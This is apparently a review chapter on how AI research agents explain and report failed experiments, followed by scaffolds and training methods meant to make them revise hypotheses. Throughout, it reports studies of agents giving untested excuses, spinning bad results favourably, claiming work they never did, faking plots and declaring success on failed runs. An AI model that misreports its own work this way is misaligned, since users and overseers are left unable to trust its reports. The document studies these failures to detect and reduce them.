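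The studies also have different implications for scaffolds. Ríos-García and colleagues found little difference between two simple scaffolds. In LUCA, giving models the predictions raised some models' accuracy from little better than chance to nearly perfect. Those predictions came from researchers who knew how the system worked, which isn't possible in real research, but the result shows that outside help can greatly improve accuracy if it supplies the step the model can't do.

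Some newer models may be able to do more of that step themselves. The Broad Institute has posted a log in which Claude Opus 5 investigates hidden networks similar to those in LUCA. For one 61-node network, Opus 5 had only 18 units of budget for experiments, so it fitted a statistical model to its early results and used the model to predict later ones. It recorded its predictions before each batch. It got 12 of 12 right in the first batch and 6 of 9 in the second, but only 4 of 12 in the third and 1 of 9 in the fourth.

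Opus 5 traced the failures to the fitted model, which was unreliable for any node it had not tested directly. It wrote that it had changed its plan halfway through and now relied on the fitted model only where it had measurements. In another network, it dropped its assumption that influence flowed in one direction after finding two nodes that affected each other. Most of the sessions in LUCA lacked this sequence of deriving a prediction, comparing it with the result, and changing the theory. However, the log is Opus 5's own account and includes no score for its final theories.

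## How models explain and report failed experiments

Opus 5's log shows how much readers depend on an agent's own account of its work, because few of them will check the code and results behind it. Critics who say that AI invents convenient explanations for failed experiments have this problem in mind, but a misleading account of a failure can have several causes.

### Four ways to misreport a failure

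Suppose the chemist who saw no signal from her pollutant goes on to report that the sample contains it. Her report could be wrong in any of these ways:

| Behaviour | What she writes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Untested excuse | "The instrument was faulty." | She could have checked the instrument but didn't |
| Favourable description of a bad result | "The results are broadly consistent with the pollutant." | She saw no signal |
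| Claim of work never done | "A second instrument confirmed the finding." | She never used a second instrument |
| Honest mistake | "A repeat test gave a clear signal." | She picked up the wrong bottle for the repeat test |

A person makes an honest mistake when she writes something false that she believes. Nobody can check whether a language model believes what it writes, so we call an agent's error an honest mistake if nothing the agent had found by the time it reported contradicted its report. Some cases remain hard to classify, because an agent may have evidence against its report in the trace and fail to use it.

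### Why an explanation may not give the real cause

A model's explanation of a failed experiment is predicted text, like everything else it writes. The explanation can be accurate, because the context includes the agent's actions and results. But the model can name a cause without first finding out what caused the failure. If several causes fit the context equally well, it may state any of them in the same confident tone.

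A model's explanation of its own reasoning can also be plausible without describing how it reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A, followed by a new question. The models often chose A even when it was wrong, and wrote out reasoning that supported A without mentioning the pattern. Those models are long out of date, but *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) applies the finding to today's research agents, noting that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process behind its answer even when it has no incentive to deceive. A more recent example is Gemini 2.5 Pro's plausible report, in the ProteinWorld experiments, of a simulation that it had no means of running.

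Models generate confessions the same way they generate other text, so a confession may not accurately describe what the model did. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle physics. When he questioned one term in a formula, Claude replied, "You're right, I was just masking the problem." A model is likely to write this after an expert finds a fault, so the reply is weak evidence of what Claude had been doing earlier. The altered plots that Schwartz found are much better evidence. He writes that Claude faked results, hoping he wouldn't notice. The plots show that the results were false, but they don't show that Claude intended to deceive him.

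Training text may also make some explanations of failure more likely than others. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) quotes two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found GPT-5 Pro overconfident in the power of existing methods. This did not surprise them, because mathematicians seldom publish discussions of why an obvious approach fails. With few such discussions in their training text, models get little training in predicting them. Later training that rewards pleasing answers may add to the effect.

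### Excuses and explanations that the agent did not test

Trehan and Chopra built a system of six agents, with Claude Code as the programmer, and had it attempt four machine-learning projects from idea to finished paper. Three failed. When an experiment crashed, the programming agent often attributed the crash to how the code imported its software libraries. It then went back to older versions that were common in its training data and insisted that this was right. An import error is a reasonable first guess, but it becomes an excuse if the agent never checks whether the import caused the crash.

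The agents also described failures favourably. In one project, the agent had to combine two published methods for planning with a model of the environment. It ran into computing limits after completing 1% of the training. It then replaced the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one, and described the change as far more efficient and in line with cutting-edge research. The experiment that Trehan and Chopra had asked for had not taken place.

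*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet: Lessons from Four Autonomous Research Attempts* lists "overexcitement that declares success despite obvious failures" among six recurring problems. People had to tone down overoptimistic claims in the drafts, and people rather than agents ended most of the failed experiments. But the one project that succeeded led to a paper about a negative result, which showed that a proposed method for detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards doesn't work reliably. A conference for papers with AI systems as first authors accepted it as one of 48 papers from 254 valid submissions. So the system oversold some failures, but it could also write a whole paper about another when people edited the text.

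*Position*, by the physicist Steven Eulig, is the most direct test of whether agents explain away their own data. Eulig gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simulation of a light detector embedded in ice and asked whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. In 4 of 20 runs, the agent reached a result that looked right but defended it with a physical explanation that its own data contradicted or did not support as broadly as it claimed. The same happened in 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini 2.5 models.

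Three of the Claude runs wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of photons than muons. The agents had calculated what share of each event's photons arrived in roughly the first quarter of the time between its first photon and its last. At a distance of 10 metres, this share averaged 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. But electrons produce about eight times as many photons, so a few late arrivals stretch the event and leave most of the photons in its first quarter. When Eulig instead measured the share arriving in the first nanosecond, it was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

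None of the three agents made that second calculation, which would have revealed the contradiction in their raw data, so these cases look like honest mistakes. Many physicists would also think of the agents' explanation first, since an electron's light does come from a more compact region.

A fourth Claude run is harder to excuse. After rejecting the false statement about electrons in its instructions, the agent chose to measure the spread of the arrival times and claimed that the geometry of a muon's path spreads them by 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its table gave a spread of 6.7 nanoseconds at 10 metres. The agent also dismissed the better measure, the share of photons in the first nanosecond, saying that the direction of the difference was unreliable, but its table contradicted this too. This is an untested excuse that the agent could have tested just by rereading its results.

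Eulig defined these failures and applied the definition himself, and he presents the 28 runs as evidence that the failure exists, not of how common it is. In seven of the runs, the agent avoided the failure by not explaining its final choice. He also describes the agents' stated reasoning as a faithful record of how they reached their conclusions, but acknowledges elsewhere that he did not verify this, so an agent could have picked its quantity for one reason and written down another.

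### Favourable descriptions of bad results

When a model describes a bad result favourably, it often still reports the result itself. In 2024, the creators of The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that takes a machine-learning project from idea to paper, reported that it put a positive spin even on negative results. One of its papers described a rise in a score from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement, although lower scores were better. Readers could catch the error because the paper gave both numbers.

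Leaving out unfavourable results is harder to catch. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 test in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. If 20 runs differ only by chance, the best one will look like progress. The agents mentioned the selection in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they had noticed it. After the evaluator corrected for the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

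### Work that the agent had not done

Schwartz's account of his project, which Anthropic published in March 2026, contains several cases of the most serious behaviour. He chose a problem suited to a second-year graduate student, about the shape of the spray of particles from an electron–positron collision, and gave Claude only written instructions. Within three days, Claude produced a professional-looking draft in which theory and simulation agreed.

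When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of finding the errors that made them differ. He had also asked for an uncertainty band based on three standard sources. Claude dropped one because it made the band too wide, then smoothed the curve. The resulting plot looked like the output of the standard calculation, which Claude had not carried out. Claude also described results as "verified" without checking them. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas agreed with simpler known ones, it produced documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper.

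The worst error in the draft was of a different kind and seems to have been an honest mistake. The formula on which everything else depended was wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz also missed the error at first because the formula looked natural. When he told Claude which part was wrong, it derived the missing piece and corrected the formula.

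The finished paper contains a new theorem and took two weeks instead of the usual year, so false reports along the way did not prevent a valuable result. However, an expert had to check every step because of them. Schwartz describes one project from memory and records, and does not count how many of Claude's claims were false.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide such a count on a larger scale in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, most from US Department of Energy laboratories, each proposed one or more unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, 15 in all. Nine agents attempted each follow-up and submitted a paper with its code and logs. The agents' instructions specified what would count as a breach of integrity. An automated judge running on GPT-6 Astra then compared the papers with the code and logs.

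Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity review. A paper could fail for more than one reason:

| Problem | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper and its code did not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claimed work that the agent had not completed | 68 |
| The code contained fixed results presented as computed ones | 2 |

The third row most clearly measures claims of work that was never done, and it covers half of the papers. The other rows mix several behaviours. For example, a mismatch with the code could be a false claim or a description left over from before the agent changed its program.

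The overall figure also depends on a strict rule that a paper failed if it broke even one condition. Claude Opus 5.5 met 90% of the individual integrity conditions, but only 4 of its 15 papers met all of them. If Lee and colleagues had accepted papers that met at least 90% of the conditions, 31 of the 135 would have passed instead of 21, which is still less than a quarter.

The researchers read the traces of 64 of the papers to see how the failures arose, and found that in 58 of them, agents had checked their own work too leniently. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched them. It then wrote a checking program that took its list of experiments from the launcher instead of the original plan, so the checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. The agent's claim was false, but it was an honest mistake because it was based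 on a check the agent had run.

In another trace, GPT-5.6 Sol tried repeatedly to improve a method, acknowledged that it still missed its targets, and disclosed the shortfall in its paper. Lee and colleagues criticise the agent for giving up on the objective, but it made no excuse, and a human scientist might well have written the same paper.

Most AI-written papers fail an integrity review. To test whether the agents make up their data, Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run than the paper stated. A minority had no source at all. Overt cheating, such as using test answers during development, almost never showed up in the checks.

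When an agent reports a number from the wrong run, it may have made a copying error or chosen the run that looked best. Copying errors should make results look worse about as often as better, so researchers could distinguish the two causes by recording the direction of each error.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had a model from another company grade 30 of the papers using the original instructions. It passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had. The figure of 114 therefore depends partly on which model is the judge, though the second judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order.

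### Final messages that report success

Other researchers have examined only the last message of each run, which is often all that a user reads. In *FrontierChallenge*, Su, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 97 scientific tasks, such as measuring how fast cells close a wound in a series of microscope images. Ten models made 970 attempts in the Claude Code scaffold, and 849 did not pass. In 641 of those (75.5%), the final message contained words suggesting the task was complete.

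That number doesn't show mass deception. To pass, a run had to score at least 99.9 out of 100, and many runs that failed were nearly complete. A program searched the messages for certain words, so a message that announced a finished analysis counted even if the only fault was an inadequate figure. Completion language was also less common after bad failures, appearing in 61% of runs that scored below 50 and in more than 78% of failed runs in every higher score range. Most of these messages could be honest mistakes or slight overstatements, and the count doesn't separate them from claims of work that was never done.

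A message saying that the work is complete is only weak evidence that a run passed. Successful runs ended with completion language 90.1% of the time and failed runs 75.5% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Since 121 of the 970 runs passed, a user would give a run a 12.5% chance of having passed before reading the message. After reading it, the user should raise this to only about 14.5%.

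*Multi-step SWE* (2026) found a similar pattern in software projects, where agents had to keep extending their own code over many steps. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and named no shortcoming, compared with 73% of steps that passed. The agents were rarely short of time, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. In many of the failures, the agent's own session contained evidence of the defect, but the agent either explained it away or stopped anyway. Agents that explained the evidence away relied on an untested excuse, although they could usually have run another test within minutes.

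Agents seldom report that they have failed. *EngiWorld* (2026), a test of professional engineering work, classifies 3,366 failed runs by how they ended. Agents declared the work complete in 1,658 of them and declared failure in 167. Nearly all the rest ran out of turns. When agents judged their own failed work, they were therefore wrong 91% of the time.

Many wrong verdicts arise because a model checks only part of its work and then reports on all of it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 claims as overstating what the agent's work had achieved, 69% of all the unfaithful claims in the study. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the change the user had asked for never arrived. The agent really had passed the tests, which makes this look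 like an honest mistake. In 56 of the claims, the agent relied on an intermediate step or a limited check to infer that a feature worked.

A reader often can't tell which behaviour produced a false report. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real programming sessions. In one, a developer asked an agent to check a feature item by item. The agent answered that it had reviewed everything, including by running the code, and that all 10 tasks were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column it needed. The agent may have claimed a check that it never ran, or run one that missed the fault. The researchers recorded that the cause could not be determined.

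### Agents that gave up early or corrected themselves

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found something close to the opposite of what we would expect if models simply protected their hypotheses, namely that unsupervised agents would report too many successes. The team gave the research question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results.

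The agents proposed hypotheses much like those of the human authors, but soon rejected them after tests on small datasets they had built by hand or generated artificially. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They stopped after using less than half of their budget. Both papers presented negative results as substantial findings, and both reviewers rejected the papers.

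A null result from a small experiment is often too weak to justify abandoning a hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and an experiment would detect the effect 30% of the time if it were real and give a false positive 5% of the time if it were not. A null result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74, which lowers the hypothesis's probability to about 42%. An agent that reports the hypothesis as refuted overstates its evidence as much as one that reports a weak positive result as proof.

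This is one of the four behaviours, describing a bad result favourably, although the agents made the study look better rather than the hypothesis. They did disclose the weaknesses. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and added caveats in response. The caveats made the papers more honest, but the agents could have used their remaining money to run larger experiments. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures. Because they studied only two research questions, they can't say how common it is for agents to give up this early.

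The largest body of evidence on self-correction comes from a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the company alphaXiv. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents from 35 laboratories worked for twelve weeks, posting studies on a shared server and reviewing one another's work. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, making 32 corrections in total, often within hours of announcing a result. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

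One agent withdrew its own study after finding that the correct answers had leaked into the test. It found the leak less than two minutes after another agent, which edited the community's journal, warned of gaps between code and claims in other submissions. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

These agents also misdescribed failures. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated it as proof that no effect existed, as did the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Some agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. The AI Scientist's creators called this kind of error "bug-as-insight reframing" in a list of failures they published in 2026. The reframing may begin as an honest mistake, but the agents could have found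 the error messages by looking at their raw output.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports better results in theoretical work than *Into the Unknown*, where half of the papers contained a false claim of completed work. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a topic in optimisation or physical science, access to the literature and an instruction to make real and correct progress. Within weeks the agents had written more notes, drafts and proofs than the two researchers could review in months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but that part may contain smaller errors, and the rest may contain major ones.

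### What might explain the difference

The choice of model clearly affects whether a paper passes an integrity review. In *Into the Unknown*, 11 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, as did 6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's, but none of the other six agents' papers did. Astra was also the judge and may have favoured its own work, but a second judge from a different company ranked the companies in the same order, which suggests that favouritism doesn't fully explain the differences.

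*CodeActionBench* (2026) gives independent evidence. Its agents write programs that control a robot arm, and a separate program checks whether each attempt succeeded. Astra correctly reported failure in 70% of its failed attempts, while two systems that ran on Claude Opus did so in 37% and 29%. Part of this gap arises because the Opus systems more often stopped without giving a verdict. But among the failed attempts with a verdict, Astra was right 82% of the time and the Opus systems about half the time.

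In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the underlying fault lies in the models, not the scaffolds. They examined 800 research runs, sorted the failures into 45 patterns, and attribute most of these to agents not checking what they have written against what they found. The same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. But six of the eight used the same scaffold, and no model ran in more than one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. Fei and colleagues also leave open whether a better scaffold could make up for the lack of checking.

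Incentives and supervision may account for some of the self-correction. In Ahmad and Schmidgall's study, negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, so an agent lost nothing by withdrawing a claim. The agents worked in public, and others could rerun their code. The first laboratory also had a structured process for replicating results, which may be why so many of its agents corrected themselves. Schwartz's close supervision allowed him to catch Claude's false results but did not stop Claude from reporting them. He also noticed that if he pressed Claude for long enough, it would give him the answer he seemed to want.

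The strongest pattern in the evidence is that agents succeed more often when they check their results against something outside their own expectations. The clearest example is in *Experience Rot* (2026), where agents had experience with a tool whose correct usage had since changed. In 184 runs from one set, the agents used the old form and did not look at the result, and 183 of those runs failed. In another 97, the agents used the old form but then read the result back, and 94 of those runs succeeded because the agents could see the error and fix it. Across the experiments with full documentation, 347 of 348 failed runs with outdated experience ended with the agent reporting that the task was done. Most of these reports were probably honest mistakes, since an agent that never looks at the result has no evidence of failure to explain away.

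The agents chose whether to read the result back, so careful agents may have succeeded partly for other reasons. But all 281 had made the same initial error, and the success rate went from less than 1% to 97%.

A check helps only if it can show that the agent is wrong. In *Multi-step SWE*, agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, whereas in successful runs of the same steps they compared the program with an independent reference. Fable 5's count of 41 out of 41 came from a checker that repeated the agent's omission. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent review every result, and a computer verified some of the proofs line by line, so a persuasive account of a broken proof would not have been enough to pass.

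Most experiments have no equivalent of a proof checker. A scientist can rerun an agent's code to confirm that it produced a null result, but has to test the agent's explanation separately to learn whether the hypothesis was wrong, the instrument was faulty or the sample was too small.

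## Methods for making agents revise their hypotheses

Researchers have built tools for most of the steps at which agents go wrong: keeping track of hypotheses, predicting results, choosing tests, diagnosing failures and reporting what happened. As an example of a common kind of failure these tools have to address, suppose an agent proposes a new method for training image classifiers. It trains three classifiers with the new method and three with the standard one, and finds no difference in average accuracy.

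### A training method that fails to beat its baseline

The idea may be wrong, or the test may have been too weak. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which could easily hide a gain of one point. The code may also have a bug that stops it from ever applying the new method, in which case the agent compared the standard method with itself.

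Two follow-up experiments can distinguish between these explanations. The first trains 30 classifiers with each method, which cuts the standard error to about 0.26 points. The second raises the new method's main setting so high that training should fail if the code applies the method at all.

| Explanation | 30 runs of each method | Extreme setting | What these two results would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
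| The idea is wrong | No gain | Accuracy collapses | Dropping the hypothesis for this kind of classifier |
| The test was too weak | Gain of about one point | Accuracy collapses | Keeping the hypothesis and reporting a small gain |
| The code has a bug | No gain | No change | Fixing the bug and starting again, since the first result says nothing about the idea |
| None of these | Gain | No change | Looking for another explanation, such as a second difference between the two programs |

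Even in the first row, 30 runs of each method can rule out only gains larger than about half a point. But an agent that stops after the first six runs and blames a weak test has made an ad hoc rescue, and one that drops the idea at that point has given up too early.

### Recording beliefs

In a long transcript, an agent can easily lose track of rival explanations. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* proposes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP), which records them in a permanent log. The agent gives each hypothesis a starting probability and a reason for it. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence, and if the evidence is a calculation, the agent must also certify that the result is trustworthy. The software accepts a verdict of "supported" only if the probability is 80% or above, and "refuted" only if it is 20% or below. The agent can shelve a hypothesis that it can't test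 further, but has to say why.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* tested HEP with agents running on GPT-5.5. The agents investigated which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces favours in three families of compounds, and why. In one family, an agent gave a textbook explanation a 50% chance of being right, then lowered this to 14% after testing it. The agent's estimate for a refined version fell from 58% to 18%. These failures led it to a different explanation, which became part of its final rule.

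For comparison, a planning agent with the same model and tools spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The paper concludes that explicit revision did not emerge from planning alone. But the comparison covers only three runs of each agent, and the result is partly due to the setup, because the HEP agent had a tool for changing probabilities, each successful use of which counted as an update, and the planner had no such tool. The paper suggests that a prompt about beliefs might have been enough to produce updates, but doesn't try one. It also doesn't compare the accuracy of the two agents' conclusions.

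The agent also chooses the probabilities itself. In one example, a single result lowered a hypothesis from 35% to 16%. By Bayes' rule, this drop is correct if the result was nearly three times as probable when the hypothesis is false as when it is true. HEP doesn't require the agent to state these two probabilities, so a reader can't check the size of the drop. Training with confidence targets might make the stated numbers more accurate, but it would not supply the missing calculation.

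Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 70% ended as supported. The agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that were likely to be true, or it may not have tested those hypotheses hard enough. Weaker models also struggled to use the protocol. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

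HEP is most useful when a project spans several conversations or several people, because models can give inconsistent probabilities in separate conversations. In the training example, HEP would keep all three explanations on record, but the agent would still have to work out what each one predicts.

### Deriving predictions

In the simulated gene networks of LUCA, agents could interpret results when researchers supplied the predictions, but often failed when they had to derive the predictions themselves. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses executable models to derive predictions. Each hypothesis is a structural causal model, a set of equations that describes how every quantity depends on the others and what happens when someone changes one of them.

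The agent keeps several such models at once. In each round it does the following:

1. It chooses an experiment for which the models' predictions differ most.
2. It records each model's prediction, then runs the experiment.
3. It describes any pattern in the errors and changes the equations to account for it, preferring small changes.
4. It checks the revised models against all earlier results and discards any that no longer fit.

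In one artificial world, the agent first hypothesized a force that weakened in proportion to distance. Its predictions were too high at intermediate distances, so by round 30 it had added a factor that made the force fade faster. By round 59 it had corrected the remaining errors at short range and found the true law.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 22 such worlds with invented physics. With GPT-5.5, an ordinary agent succeeded in 7% of attempts, while an agent using the method succeeded in 56%. They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

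| GPT-5.5 agent | Score for explaining the world |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 52% |
| Best of four rival methods | 51% |
| Full EvoSCM | 75% |
| EvoSCM with freely rewritten models | 71% |
| EvoSCM with one hypothesis at a time | 63% |
| EvoSCM with hypotheses in ordinary prose | 48% |
| EvoSCM with random experiments | 47% |

The equations and the choice of experiments matter most. Without either, the agent did slightly worse than an ordinary one. The revision rules add much less. The method also helped with 45 simulated gene networks. GPT-5.6 Luna used it to recover the exact network in 77% of cases, compared with 19% for an ordinary agent and 34% for the best rival method.

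All of these tests were simulations in which a correct set of equations existed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real measurements are noisier and real experiments cost more. EvoSCM also requires causal graphs without loops, so it could not directly represent LUCA networks in which genes affect one another in a loop. The method is worth using when predictions take more calculation than a model can do in its written reasoning. A small table is enough for the failed training method.

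### Choosing experiments by calculation

If an agent can state how likely each result is under each explanation, a program can calculate which experiment would teach it most. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, apply this idea to guessing games. The language model suggests hypotheses and questions. Software then drops any hypothesis that makes an earlier answer too improbable and gives the remaining ones equal weight. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain:

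expected gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer if the hypothesis is known)

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a set of probabilities, calculated as the sum of −p log₂ p and measured in bits. The second term removes questions with unpredictable answers. For example, whether a mystery celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal is uncertain, but the answer would do little to identify the celebrity.

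Suppose the agent whose training method failed assigns a probability of 50% to a bug, 30% to the idea being wrong and 20% to the test being too weak. It will count any difference above half a point as a gain.

| Next experiment | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Extreme setting | 1.00 bit |
| 30 new runs of each method | 0.58 bits |
| 3 new runs of each method | 0.10 bits |

The extreme setting is the best choice, and it may take only one run. Repeating the original test would be almost useless.

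BED-LLM raised success at Twenty Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simple prompting, across six models and three kinds of target. GPT-4o identified 93 of 100 animals with the method and 45 without it. It identified 62 when prompted to reason before each question, and 70 when it picked from the same candidate questions by its own judgement. It identified only 25 when the researchers stopped filtering out hypotheses that conflicted with earlier answers.

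That filter is too crude for most laboratories. In the example of the chemist and the suspect instrument, the null result had a probability of 13.5% if the pollutant was present. Depending on the cutoff, the filter would either rule out the pollutant or leave it and its rival at 50% each, when the pollutant's correct probability is 37.5%. The language model also still supplies the probabilities of the answers, so the software can't correct the model's mistakes about what an experiment would show.

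The main tests used models from 2024. Newer reasoning models may not need external software to track their beliefs, as Filbry and colleagues found, and a model that can run code can often write the calculation itself. External calculation is still useful for cheaper models, and for experiments so expensive that choosing them slightly better saves more than the extra computing costs.

### Diagnosing a failed run

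Many research agents respond to a failed experiment by writing a single reflection on what went wrong, which commits them to one cause. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a system that makes the agent consider several possible causes. If a run produces no measurements, SAGE sends the code for repair. Otherwise, the model writes three to five explanations, each citing evidence from the run, and classifies each as a problem with the method or with the design of the experiment.

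A separate model call, acting as a sceptical critic, checks the explanations against their evidence and scores how serious each problem is. The top explanation then determines, by a fixed rule, whether the agent accepts the result, adjusts the method, redesigns the experiment or replaces the hypothesis.

SAGE produced usable measurements for 11 of 12 research topics, compared with 5 for the same system with ordinary reflection. In a forecasting project, SAGE repaired a program that had run no experiment, then detected implausibly large error scores and traced them to a wrong denominator.

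Two of the ordinary system's failures were technical accidents unrelated to its method. Without those topics, SAGE succeeded on 9 of 10 and reflection on 5 of 10, which is still a large difference. But many of the failures were programs that measured nothing, and SAGE handles those outside the step that compares explanations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of considering several causes. A further test comes closer to isolating it by having the system generate only one explanation. The papers' quality scores then ranged from 3 to 7 out of 10, compared with 5 to 8 for the full system.

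SAGE also chooses among explanations without running an experiment to distinguish them. Its score measures how serious a problem would be, so a serious but unlikely cause could outrank a minor, more likely one. In the training example, the bug produces normal-looking numbers, so SAGE would not send it straight to code repair. It did catch one problem of this kind, when supposedly different conditions gave bit-for-bit identical results.

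If a judge is confident that a run produced valid data, SAGE may refine the method but may not discard the hypothesis. This rule prevents the agent from abandoning a hypothesis after a weak test. However, if the hypothesis is wrong, the rule also encourages the agent to keep making adjustments after a fair negative result, a behaviour that critics of AI scientists complain about.

Three machine-learning researchers who didn't know which system had written each paper gave SAGE's papers on six topics an average of 5.67 out of 10, compared with 4.72 for those of AI-Scientist-v2, an established rival. An AI reviewer applying the standards of a major conference gave SAGE's papers only 2.25. SAGE is most useful for getting stalled computer experiments to run. To find out why a working experiment gave a null result, an agent still needs follow-up tests that can distinguish between the possible explanations.

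### Checking the report

An agent can diagnose a failure correctly and still report a success. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) adds two checks to prevent this. Before the experiment, the agent must list the files and measurements that would prove it had finished. Afterwards, a program looks for them in a separate record of runs and blocks any claim whose evidence is missing.

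Without these checks, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet claimed success on all eight test tasks, but Chen could not verify any of the claims. With both checks, seven tasks passed and the system blocked the eighth before it ran. The time needed rose by about 8%, from 24 minutes to 26.

The first result makes the unchecked agent look worse than the evidence supports. The agent didn't have to save its work in the record that Chen later searched, so a missing entry doesn't prove that it had done nothing. Chen ran each task only once, arguing that the outcome was all or nothing, but an agent can save its files in one run and not save them in the next.

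The case for the check before the experiment is also weaker than Chen suggests. When only the check after the experiment was used, Chen counts two of the eight tasks as hallucinations, even though that check caught and blocked both claims. The earlier check prevented wasted runs, but it wasn't needed to stop a false report in these two cases.

A list written in advance can prevent some errors. It could have caught the four planned experiments that Claude Fable 5 left out of its count of 41 out of 41. But EviBound mainly checks that work exists, not that it is right, so the training run with the bug would pass because it finished and saved an accuracy figure.

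SAGE has a related check that blanks out numbers in tables if it can't trace them to a measurement. One of its papers still had the wrong dataset name in the text. Checks like these are worth having whenever an agent reports on its own work, because they take little effort to run and don't rely on the agent's account.

Fewer systems check whether the claims themselves are true. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviewed 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run. Of the nine that worked in a closed loop, only one had an externally validated check inside the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

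### Training models to update

Developers can also train models to update their hypotheses better. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu et al. (2025) trained models to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule, and report that the skill carried over to new domains. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without such training often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

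In each of five rounds of the main task, the model recommends one of three flights to a user, then learns which one the user preferred. It has to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, number of stops and departure time. The researchers trained one copy of the model on the user's choices and another on the Bayesian program's recommendations, including the wrong ones.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), the copy trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, the copy trained on the true answers 69%, and the original model about a third of the time, which is no better than chance. Early in a conversation, the evidence may favour a flight that the user turns out not to want. Training on the program's recommendations rewards the model for choosing that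 flight, while training on the true answers penalises it.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked for beliefs in the models' internal states. They could decode the user's probable preferences more accurately from the copy trained on the program than from the other copy. When they altered these beliefs, the recommendations changed to some extent, so the model was partly using them. Transferring the beliefs to the other copy improved its recommendations, but not to the first copy's level.

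This kind of training suits models that must respond to evidence quickly, without long reasoning or extra software. But it needs a training task with a computable right answer, and choosing flights is much simpler than interpreting an experiment. Like ProteinWorld, the flight task also doesn't require the model to suspect faulty instruments or think of missing hypotheses.

### Whether scaffolds can help

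EvoSCM is strong evidence against the general claim by Ríos-García and colleagues that better scaffolds can't repair poor reasoning. They based that claim on the scaffold's 1.5% share of the explained variation. GPT-5.4 with EvoSCM scored 65% for explaining the invented worlds, while the newer GPT-5.5 scored 52% as an ordinary agent, so the scaffold mattered more than the newer model in that test.

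EvoSCM and BED-LLM do some of the work of deriving predictions and choosing experiments for the agent, whereas the simple scaffolds that Ríos-García and colleagues compared did neither. HEP mainly has the agent write down its beliefs, and *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* also states that a scaffold can't replace a capable model. In EvoSCM's tests, the version that kept hypotheses in prose did no better than an ordinary agent, which suggests that writing hypotheses down does little by itself.

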